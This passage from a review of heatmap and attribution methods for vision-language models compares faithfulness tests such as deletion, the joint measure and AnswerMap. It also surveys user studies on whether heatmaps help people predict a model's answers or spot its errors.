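If the model needs both the image and the text, a map with the right words but the wrong patches gets 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0, so the measure rewards finding the right place in the image. If the text alone is enough, every map gets 0 and the question does not affect the comparison.

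In the last row, where either input is enough, the correct map scores −1, but a map that highlights nothing relevant leaves all four probabilities at 1 and scores 0. The joint measure therefore still penalises a good map in one kind of redundancy, although Ky and colleagues present it as the remedy. Their choice of benchmarks should make such questions less common.

A check on 200 examples compared the measure with a much slower calculation of the interaction between image and text. The rank correlation was 0.92, and the measure took 11 seconds per example instead of 281. The correlation was 0.90 even for random maps. The check shows that the measure approximates the slow calculation well, but not that a high score means a faithful map.

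The next table gives each method's advantage over a random map, adjusted for differences between models, benchmarks and questions. AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for attention layers. LLaVA-CAM and TAM were designed for vision-language models. LLaVA-CAM is related to Grad-CAM, while TAM scores each patch by how strongly its activations point to the generated word.

| Method | Advantage over random |
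|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.029 |
| Rollout | 0.028 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.026 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.017 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.011 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.008 |
| TAM | 0.008 |

These differences are small on a scale that goes up to 1. AttnLRP scored 0.102 on average and random maps scored 0.073, which is above zero because removal in any order eventually destroys the answer. The standard deviation across individual questions was larger than that gap, at least 0.10 for every method. All eight advantages are statistically significant, but significance is easy to achieve with complete benchmarks and does not make an individual heatmap trustworthy.

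The ranking also reflects how the team implemented each method. They ran Integrated Gradients with only five steps, instead of the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. They left out a rule that the inventors of AttnLRP advise for the image encoder, because it caused numerical errors. They adapted Grad-CAM by using layer 7 of the language model, and its low score may not hold for the many other possible adaptations.

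Ky and colleagues suspect that LLaVA-CAM and TAM do badly because they pick out conspicuous objects, much as an object detector would. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides some support by comparing heatmaps for object words in captions with the outlines of the objects. On Qwen2-VL with 2 billion parameters, the average overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 27.4% for TAM and 24.8% for LLaVA-CAM, but only 9.9% for AttnLRP and 5.7% for rollout. This is nearly the reverse of the order in the joint test, so choosing a method by how well its maps fit the objects would have meant choosing one from the bottom of the table above. The comparison is loose, though, because the task and the models differ.

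### Asking the model about strips of the image

*AnswerMap* (2026) proposes a map that needs neither gradients nor attention weights. It cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips and shows the model one strip at a time, without the rest of the image. Each time, it asks whether the thing in the user's query is present. From the scores z that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its reply, it computes

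p = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

A cell's value is the product of the values for its row and its column:

M(row i, column j) = p(row i) · p(column j)

In a grid of two rows and two columns with a hydrant in the top left corner, the rows might score 0.9 and 0.1 and the columns 0.8 and 0.2. The top left cell then gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the other three get 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. The method fails when two matching objects are in opposite corners. If every row and column scores 0.9, all four cells get 0.81, including the two empty ones.

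An 8 × 8 map takes 16 queries, compared with 65 for occlusion on the same grid. Occlusion can also give a relevant cell a score of zero if the rest of the image makes up for its loss. Showing a strip alone avoids this problem because the rest of the image is hidden.

The main deletion test used Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters. The researchers took questions the model had answered correctly, painted the eight highest-ranked of the 64 cells grey and asked them again. TextVQA has questions about text in photographs, and GQA has questions about objects and their relations. The gradient-weighted relevancy method is from Chefer and colleagues. The best attention layer is the one whose map agreed most closely with where the model pointed when asked to locate objects.

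| How the deleted cells were chosen | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-weighted relevancy | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| TAM | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Rollout | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| At random | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Gradient-weighted relevancy clearly finds regions that matter. On TextVQA, painting the cells it selects grey changes about twice as many answers as painting those selected by the best attention layer. On GQA, attention and rollout do no better than random selection. Blurring the cells instead of painting them grey gives almost the same results on TextVQA, so the ranking of the methods does not depend on the grey paint.

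The researchers tested their own method, AnswerMap, with a protocol they had designed, and its lead is smaller than it appears in the table. AnswerMap beat occlusion by less than one percentage point on the 8- and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL and on the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5. Its speed advantage is more certain, at 0.4 seconds per map against 1.8 on the smallest model.

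AnswerMap may also not explain how the model reached its answer, because the map comes from 16 separate runs on strips, none of which produced that answer. It shows where the model can recognise what the query mentions. If the answer depends on that region, deleting it will change the answer, but the same would be true of a region found by a different model. *AnswerMap* does not report a comparison with maps from another model, which would show how much of the result is specific to the model under test.

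A changed answer does not always mean that the original answer depended on the deleted region. The researchers removed the whole image to find out which answers needed it. Deleting AnswerMap's region changed 57.4% of the answers that needed the image, but also 22.0% of those that did not. An answer that stays the same without any image is unlikely to depend on one region of it. When such an answer changed, the damaged image may have led the model to a new one, for example because part of a word was still legible.

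AnswerMap and occlusion need only the probabilities of the model's words, which some companies provide for closed models. *AnswerMap* shows example maps for GPT-6-sol, made through OpenAI's public interface, but gives no deletion results for that model.

### Why rollout does well in one study and badly in the other

Rollout was nearly the best method in the joint test but barely beat random deletion on TextVQA. The choice of models is the most likely reason, since most of rollout's advantage in the joint test came from InternVL.

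| Benchmark | Rollout's advantage on InternVL | On LLaVA-1.5 | On Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePOPE | 0.051 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| MMStar | 0.077 | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| CVBench | 0.076 | 0.019 | 0.005 |

The TextVQA result for rollout comes from a Qwen model, and Ky and colleagues also found that rollout had almost no effect on Qwen models. The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to from their overall rankings.

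The Qwen column calls for some caution. On Qwen2.5-VL, every method scored between −0.005 and 0.008 in the image-only test, so no map was better than random. In the other study, however, gradient-weighted relevancy had a large effect on Qwen3-VL. All eight methods may have failed on Qwen2.5-VL because of how the patches were blurred for that model, rather than because of the maps. If so, rollout's failure there is uninformative.

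Rollout also scored well on images alone, at 0.065 to 0.212 on InternVL and LLaVA-1.5, while Grad-CAM's image-only scores were mostly below zero. The inclusion of text in the joint test therefore does not explain rollout's success.

The amount of the image removed may also matter. *AnswerMap* deletes only the top eight cells, so if sink tokens occupy several of them, much of the deletion is wasted. Ky and colleagues delete patches until none are left, so a map's score also reflects how well it ranks the remaining patches. The tasks differ as well, since reading a word on a sign requires a more precise location than most yes/no questions about objects. Neither study varied these factors separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

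### Attention and correct answers

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between how compact a model's attention map was and whether its answer was correct, although people often take a sharp, compact heatmap as a sign that the model knows what it is doing. They tested LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, which have 3 to 7 billion parameters. They kept the brightest part of each attention map and counted how many separate areas it formed. Over 3,090 examples, the correlation between this count and whether the answer was correct was 0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036). A second measure, of how evenly the attention was spread, had a correlation of −0.012 with correctness.

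In one example, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. Its attention formed a single compact area, but it incorrectly answered "no".

A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 predicted the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.725, where 0.5 is chance. A simple classifier trained on the activations of one layer reached 0.956 on POPE. The network contains information about its errors that a person cannot see in the shape of a heatmap.

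A model can attend to the right region and still answer incorrectly, so these results don't show that attention maps are unfaithful. Mann and colleagues also found that masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 on PaliGemma. They give no figure for masking random patches, but Lan and colleagues provide a rough comparison. Randomly dropping 75% of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens lowered its accuracy on POPE by only about 3%. The procedures differ, but the gap suggests that the most-attended patches matter more than average.

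*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' attention with the image regions that people had marked as containing the evidence for each question. In the later layers, patches inside the marked region received much more attention than patches outside it, even when the model answered incorrectly. In one case, the later layers attended to the correct region, but the model's answer mentioned a "nano receiver", probably because the phrase often occurs with the brand name Logitech.

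Liu and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the evidence but fail to use it. It is also possible that the models never extracted the evidence, since attention weights do not show what a model took from a region. In either case, someone judging an answer cannot rely on a heatmap over the right region as a sign that the answer is more likely to be correct.

They also used attention to improve answers. For each model, they used about 100 annotated examples to find the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the evidence. They removed isolated spikes from the resulting map, smoothed it and darkened the parts of the image it didn't highlight. Across eight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points.

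The gain shows that the maps contain useful information about the image, but it is weaker evidence about how each model works. Because of technical problems, Liu and colleagues used attention from Qwen2.5-VL for four of the eight models, the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 ones. One of these four, LLaVA-NeXT with 7 billion parameters, improved the most, by 11.1 points.

A Grad-CAM method also located the evidence fairly well, ranking evidence patches above others with an AUROC of 68% to 81%, depending on the model, compared with 79% to 85% for the selected attention layers. Grad-CAM's poor result in the joint test therefore doesn't mean that its maps are always in the wrong place.

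### Heatmaps that pass deletion tests

The largest effect comes from a model trained to ground its reasoning in the image. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) added a module to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. When the model's reasoning reaches a claim that needs checking, the module inserts information from the image into the reasoning. Training gave a reward for correct answers and an extra reward if the module's attention resembled a map from a separate vision-language model.

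Zhu and colleagues then masked the regions with the most attention and measured accuracy on V* Bench, which has questions about small details in images.

| Masked regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.8% |
| Random | 77.7% |
| Most attended by the module | 36.5% |

A fall of 47.3 points, compared with 6.1 for random regions, is strong evidence that these regions matter to the answers. Questions about small details suit this test because the rest of the image rarely contains the answer and a random mask usually misses the detail.

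Zhu and colleagues were testing their own model, and their result doesn't show how much the training contributed. Masking removes the pixels for the whole model, not only for the module, so masking based on any map that highlighted the relevant detail would cause a similar fall. They don't report the obvious comparisons, which are with the attention of the original Qwen model and with the map that served as the training target.

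Maps made from ordinary attention can also pass a faithfulness test. *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) adds up the language model's attention to the image over all heads and layers, and reports that a deletion test supports the resulting maps on data visualisations. Charts, like V* Bench, may be a favourable case because the relevant information, such as a value, often appears in only one place.

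TAM does better in captioning than in the joint test. Liang and colleagues removed the 30% of the image that TAM ranked highest for an object word and kept the preceding words of the caption fixed. On Qwen2-VL with 2 billion parameters, the word's log-probability fell by an average of 2.18, which means its probability fell to about a ninth of its original value. With their refinement of TAM, the average fall was 2.40. They did not compare these results with random deletion, so part of the fall may come from general damage to the image. Still, on InternVL3 with 2 billion parameters, removing the regions chosen by an older method lowered the log-probability by only 0.68, while removing TAM's lowered it by 2.57, a difference that general damage alone cannot explain. A captioning instruction names no object, so it gives the model less help with a missing one than a question such as "Is there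 a tennis racket?"

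## Whether people can use the heatmaps

Even a faithful heatmap is useful only if people draw correct conclusions from it. Researchers have tested this by asking people to predict a network's answers, spot its mistakes or choose between two networks. Heatmaps helped with some of these tasks, but the results for visual question answering (VQA) models are mostly discouraging.

### From scores to colours

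Heatmap methods produce scores, which software then turns into colours. The software often divides each map's scores by the highest score in that map, so the strongest location always gets the brightest colour. This hides how large the original scores were. In the invented example below, the maps have peaks of 0.01 and 10 but look identical after scaling.

| Region | First map | Second map | Either map after scaling |
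|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrant | 0.01 | 10 | 1 |
| Pavement | 0.005 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Sky | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 |

If the heatmaps show Integrated Gradients scores, the first photograph raised the answer's score by a total of 0.016 and the second by 16. The model probably based its first answer on the question alone, but both heatmaps highlight a hydrant. Using the same scale for both maps, or printing the total next to each, would show the difference.

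Scaling to the maximum also hides most of the map. In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) computed Integrated Gradients for a photograph of a fireboat. After scaling, little more than the 500 strongest pixels was visible, and those 500 held only 7.7% of the total attribution. Showing 75% would require displaying pixels 25 times weaker than the strongest one. Those pixels get a value of about 10 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, which looks black.

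The usual remedy is clipping, which gives all scores above some limit the same colour. With a limit at the 99th percentile, the same pixels get a value of about 50 and become visible, but the top 1% of pixels all look equally important. Smilkov and colleagues also clip at the 99th percentile and warn that maps can otherwise be almost entirely black. On a retinal photograph with severe diabetic damage, the clipped map highlighted many small haemorrhages that the unclipped map did not show, and two ophthalmologists preferred the clipped map.

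Heatmaps often also hide whether a score is positive or negative. *Visualizing Results*, from the documentation of the heatmap library Zennit, describes the common practice of adding up a pixel's scores across colour channels, sometimes as absolute values, and then normalising. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend showing experts both signs at first, in different colours, and removing the negative scores only if they prove redundant, which they often do because positive and negative scores tend to lie on either side of the same edge.

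A colour can change meaning within one figure. In the opening figure of the Grad-CAM paper, red marks evidence for the category in the Grad-CAM maps, but blue marks it in the occlusion maps beside them.

Finally, software can tidy a map by filling small holes and deleting isolated specks. Sundararajan and colleagues found that this reduces clutter, but they acknowledge that a network may rely on a texture that looks like noise. They also warn that a display designed to highlight what people already consider important can encourage confirmation bias. A reader who sees only the finished map cannot tell which of these choices produced it.

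### The human studies in the Grad-CAM paper

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with crowd workers, using networks that recognise objects in PASCAL VOC photographs. Both studies tested Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, rather than the coarse Grad-CAM heatmap alone.

The first study used photographs with exactly two kinds of object. Its 43 workers saw maps, each made for one of the two categories, and had to say which one. The study covered 90 pairs of image and category, and each map received nine ratings. Workers were right 61.23% of the time for Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33% for deconvolution and 44.44% for guided backpropagation. Guessing would be right about half the time, so Guided Grad-CAM helped somewhat and guided backpropagation did not help at all. This fits other evidence that guided backpropagation produces nearly the same picture for every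 category.

In the second study, 54 workers compared maps from two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, on photographs that both had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to 2 (clearly VGG-16). The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

Selvaraju and colleagues compared only one pair of networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, which is too few to show that Guided Grad-CAM helps people place trust in the better model, as they conclude. VGG-16 has much smaller first-layer filters than AlexNet, and Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation copies the photograph more clearly when filters are small. Workers may simply have preferred the network with the sharper maps. A fairer test would include pairs in which the less accurate network produces the sharper maps.

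### Predicting what a VQA model will do

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) directly tested whether heatmaps help people understand a VQA model, the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network. Of the 280 crowd workers, some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others had to pick its exact answer from a list of 1,000. Each worker saw a single question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 50 training images and 50 test images.

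The explanations were Grad-CAM maps, the model's attention over the image and the question, or bars showing its confidence in its top five answers without naming them. During training, some workers also found out immediately whether the model had been right or what it had answered.

| Task | No feedback | Feedback | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the model is right | 62.66% | about 75.8% | 58.29% (always "right") |
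| Predict the exact answer | 21.27% | 51.11% | 31.43% (most common answer to that question) |

Feedback helped a great deal, but none of the explanations, including the heatmaps, made a statistically significant difference, whether workers saw them with feedback, only during training, or only in the test without feedback. After 50 examples with feedback, workers had learned, for instance, that the model was bad at counting and that it described the time as "daytime" rather than reading a clock. Chandrasekaran and colleagues admit that when they tried the task themselves, they easily saw patterns in the explanations that were not there.

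The study covered only seven questions and divided its workers among many conditions, so it could have missed a small benefit. But the maps did contain information about the model's failures. A small neural network that received the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted success or failure with 73.14% accuracy, compared with 65% for one that received the question and ordinary image features. The network had far more training examples than any worker, so it can't be fairly compared with people. Still, the result suggests that people can miss useful information in a map.

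Alipour, Schulze and colleagues got a more positive result in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020). Their 90 participants made more than 10,000 predictions of whether a VQA model would be right. One of the six groups saw no explanations. The other five each saw a different kind: attention maps; attention maps they could redraw; highlighted objects; a mixture of boxes, object relations and text; or everything at once. After each prediction, participants saw the correct answer and the model's top five answers.

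Participants with explanations predicted more accurately overall, but the improvement was statistically significant only when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001, compared with p = 0.061 when it was right). Each group had only 15 people, who each made many predictions, so these p-values may be too low if the test treated every prediction as independent. Some of the explanations also used human descriptions of the photographs, so the benefit does not come entirely from information about the model.

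Participants also rated how helpful each explanation was before they made their prediction. Higher ratings went with more accurate predictions when the model was right, but with less accurate ones when it was wrong. People probably rate an explanation as helpful when it persuades them that the model will succeed, so a high rating doesn't show that they can tell success from failure. The group that could redraw the attention maps was also more confident than the others but less accurate. Seeing every explanation at once didn't help further, and some participants said that it was too much information or that the explanations conflicted.

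*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) found that users seemed to expect a correct answer when the attention map highlighted the region they considered relevant. This rule was useless for the model they saw, because the maps' average correlation with human attention was 0.32 for correct answers and 0.31 for wrong ones. In one example, the map highlighted a dump truck, but the model called it a pickup.

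Ray and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict when the VQA model would fail, and used Grad-CAM to show which regions led to that prediction. They call the result an error map. The table shows how often users correctly predicted whether the VQA model would be right.

| What users saw with the image and question | All questions | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.18% | 64.02% | 49.31% |
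| Ordinary attention map | 56.87% | 63.16% | 49.56% |
| Selected attention map and error map | 60.00% | 59.53% | 60.42% |
| Map trained to look human, and error map | 60.13% | 65.21% | 55.06% |

Error maps helped users recognise failures, but overall accuracy rose by only three points. The second network predicts failure with about 70% accuracy, so users who were told its prediction and followed it would probably have done better than users who studied the maps. The study did not test this.

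Ray and colleagues also show that a map can be helpful without being faithful. They constructed a map that was bright in the centre when the second network predicted that the answer would be correct, and random otherwise. On their automatic measure of helpfulness, which correlated with users' accuracy, this map scored 14.51, far above any real attention map, even though it did not show which regions the VQA model used. Success at predicting a model's mistakes is therefore not evidence that a heatmap is faithful.

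### Judging image classifiers

Larger studies of image classifiers show the same tendency to believe the model. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 950 crowd workers in total. In one task, workers saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. For a bird classifier with Grad-CAM maps, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. For ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

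In the other task, workers saw maps for four possible classes, without the class names, and had to choose the correct one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Grad-CAM maps | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: find the correct class | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Birds: find the class the model chose | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet: find the correct class | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet: find the class the model chose | 48.0% | 35.6% |

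The bird maps gave workers some information about the model's choice, even when the model was wrong. In those cases, when a user most needs help, they gave almost no information about the right answer. Users therefore can't rely on the maps to catch errors. This is not necessarily a flaw in the maps, since a faithful map of a mistake shows the evidence behind the mistake.

Workers still valued explanations. Across the four explanation methods, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate than one with explanations before they would use it in a low-risk setting, and 10.9 points more accurate in a high-risk one. After they saw how they had done, they rated their own understanding slightly lower, at 3.5 out of 5, down from 3.8. Kim and colleagues note that bird experts working on a real problem might use the explanations differently.

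*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that heatmaps can help people. The study had 1,150 participants. In each of three rounds, they studied five images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output on seven new images. Heatmaps appeared only during the study phase, so participants had to learn a general rule from them. Comparison groups saw either no map or a map of conspicuous regions that was unrelated to the classifier.

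Each of the three tasks used a different classifier. The first told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second separated two families of leaves that a layperson cannot tell apart by shape. The third was a standard ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the table, 1 means the same accuracy as without a map, and an asterisk marks a significant improvement.

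| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient×Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Participants who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted the classifier's output correctly 84.1% of the time by the last round of the husky task, compared with 62.9% for those without maps. A coarse patch of colour is enough to show that a network relies on snow. In the leaf task, where the relevant features are veins and edges, the plain gradient did best and Grad-CAM's improvement was not significant. No method improved participants' predictions in the fox task.

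Selvaraju and colleagues describe a similar success from their own work. Grad-CAM maps showed that a network trained to distinguish doctors from nurses relied on faces and hair. In its training data, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the data, accuracy on new images rose from 82% to 90%. The maps gave the researchers a reason to check the training data, though anyone could have found the same problem by counting the men and women in it.

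These successes are consistent with the study by Adebayo and colleagues in which SmoothGrad maps failed to help people reject a faulty network. A visible background that explains most of a classifier's predictions is much easier to find than a hidden cue that may not appear in the images a person examines.

Colin and colleagues also asked why the maps failed on foxes. Scores on a deletion test did not predict which maps would be useful, and the relation was, if anything, slightly negative. A better predictor was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. If the map highlights the ears of both foxes, a person still doesn't know which property of the ears matters. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three tasks, which differ in many other ways. Fel similarly concludes in his thesis that heatmaps are enough to identify biases in simple settings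 but are of little use in complex ones.

### Recent studies with vision-language models

Some recent user studies measure only how good the maps look. *Saliency-R1* (2026) trains a vision-language model with a reward for better saliency maps. Twelve volunteers rated ten VQA examples from 1 to 5 for visual coherence and for relevance to the question, the model's reasoning and its answer. The average rating was 3.6 for the original model and 4.5 after training. The volunteers did not have to predict an answer or find a mistake, so their ratings measure only how plausible the maps seemed. Alipour and colleagues' participants gave high ratings to explanations that misled them, which is a good reason not to treat such ratings as a measure of usefulness.

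*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) presents a model that answers questions about documents and highlights the relevant text and the location of its answer. Participants could reliably tell correct predictions from incorrect ones and could often work out the correct answer from the explanations alone. Documents are a favourable case because someone who sees the right line of text can read the answer and check it. Participants also said they would double-check an answer even when the evidence looked strong. The paper presents this as a sign that the explanations do not cause blind trust, but self-reports are weaker evidence than observed behaviour.

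*Believing without Seeing* (2025) measures behaviour instead, though for written explanations rather than heatmaps. Participants who could not see the image had to decide whether to believe a vision-language model's answer, or say they were unsure. The study counts separately how often they believed a wrong answer and how often they rejected a right one. This distinction matters for heatmaps too, because workers in Kim and colleagues' study accepted most of the bird classifier's correct predictions but also nearly as many of its mistakes. Their trust would have seemed well placed if the study had looked only at the correct predictions.
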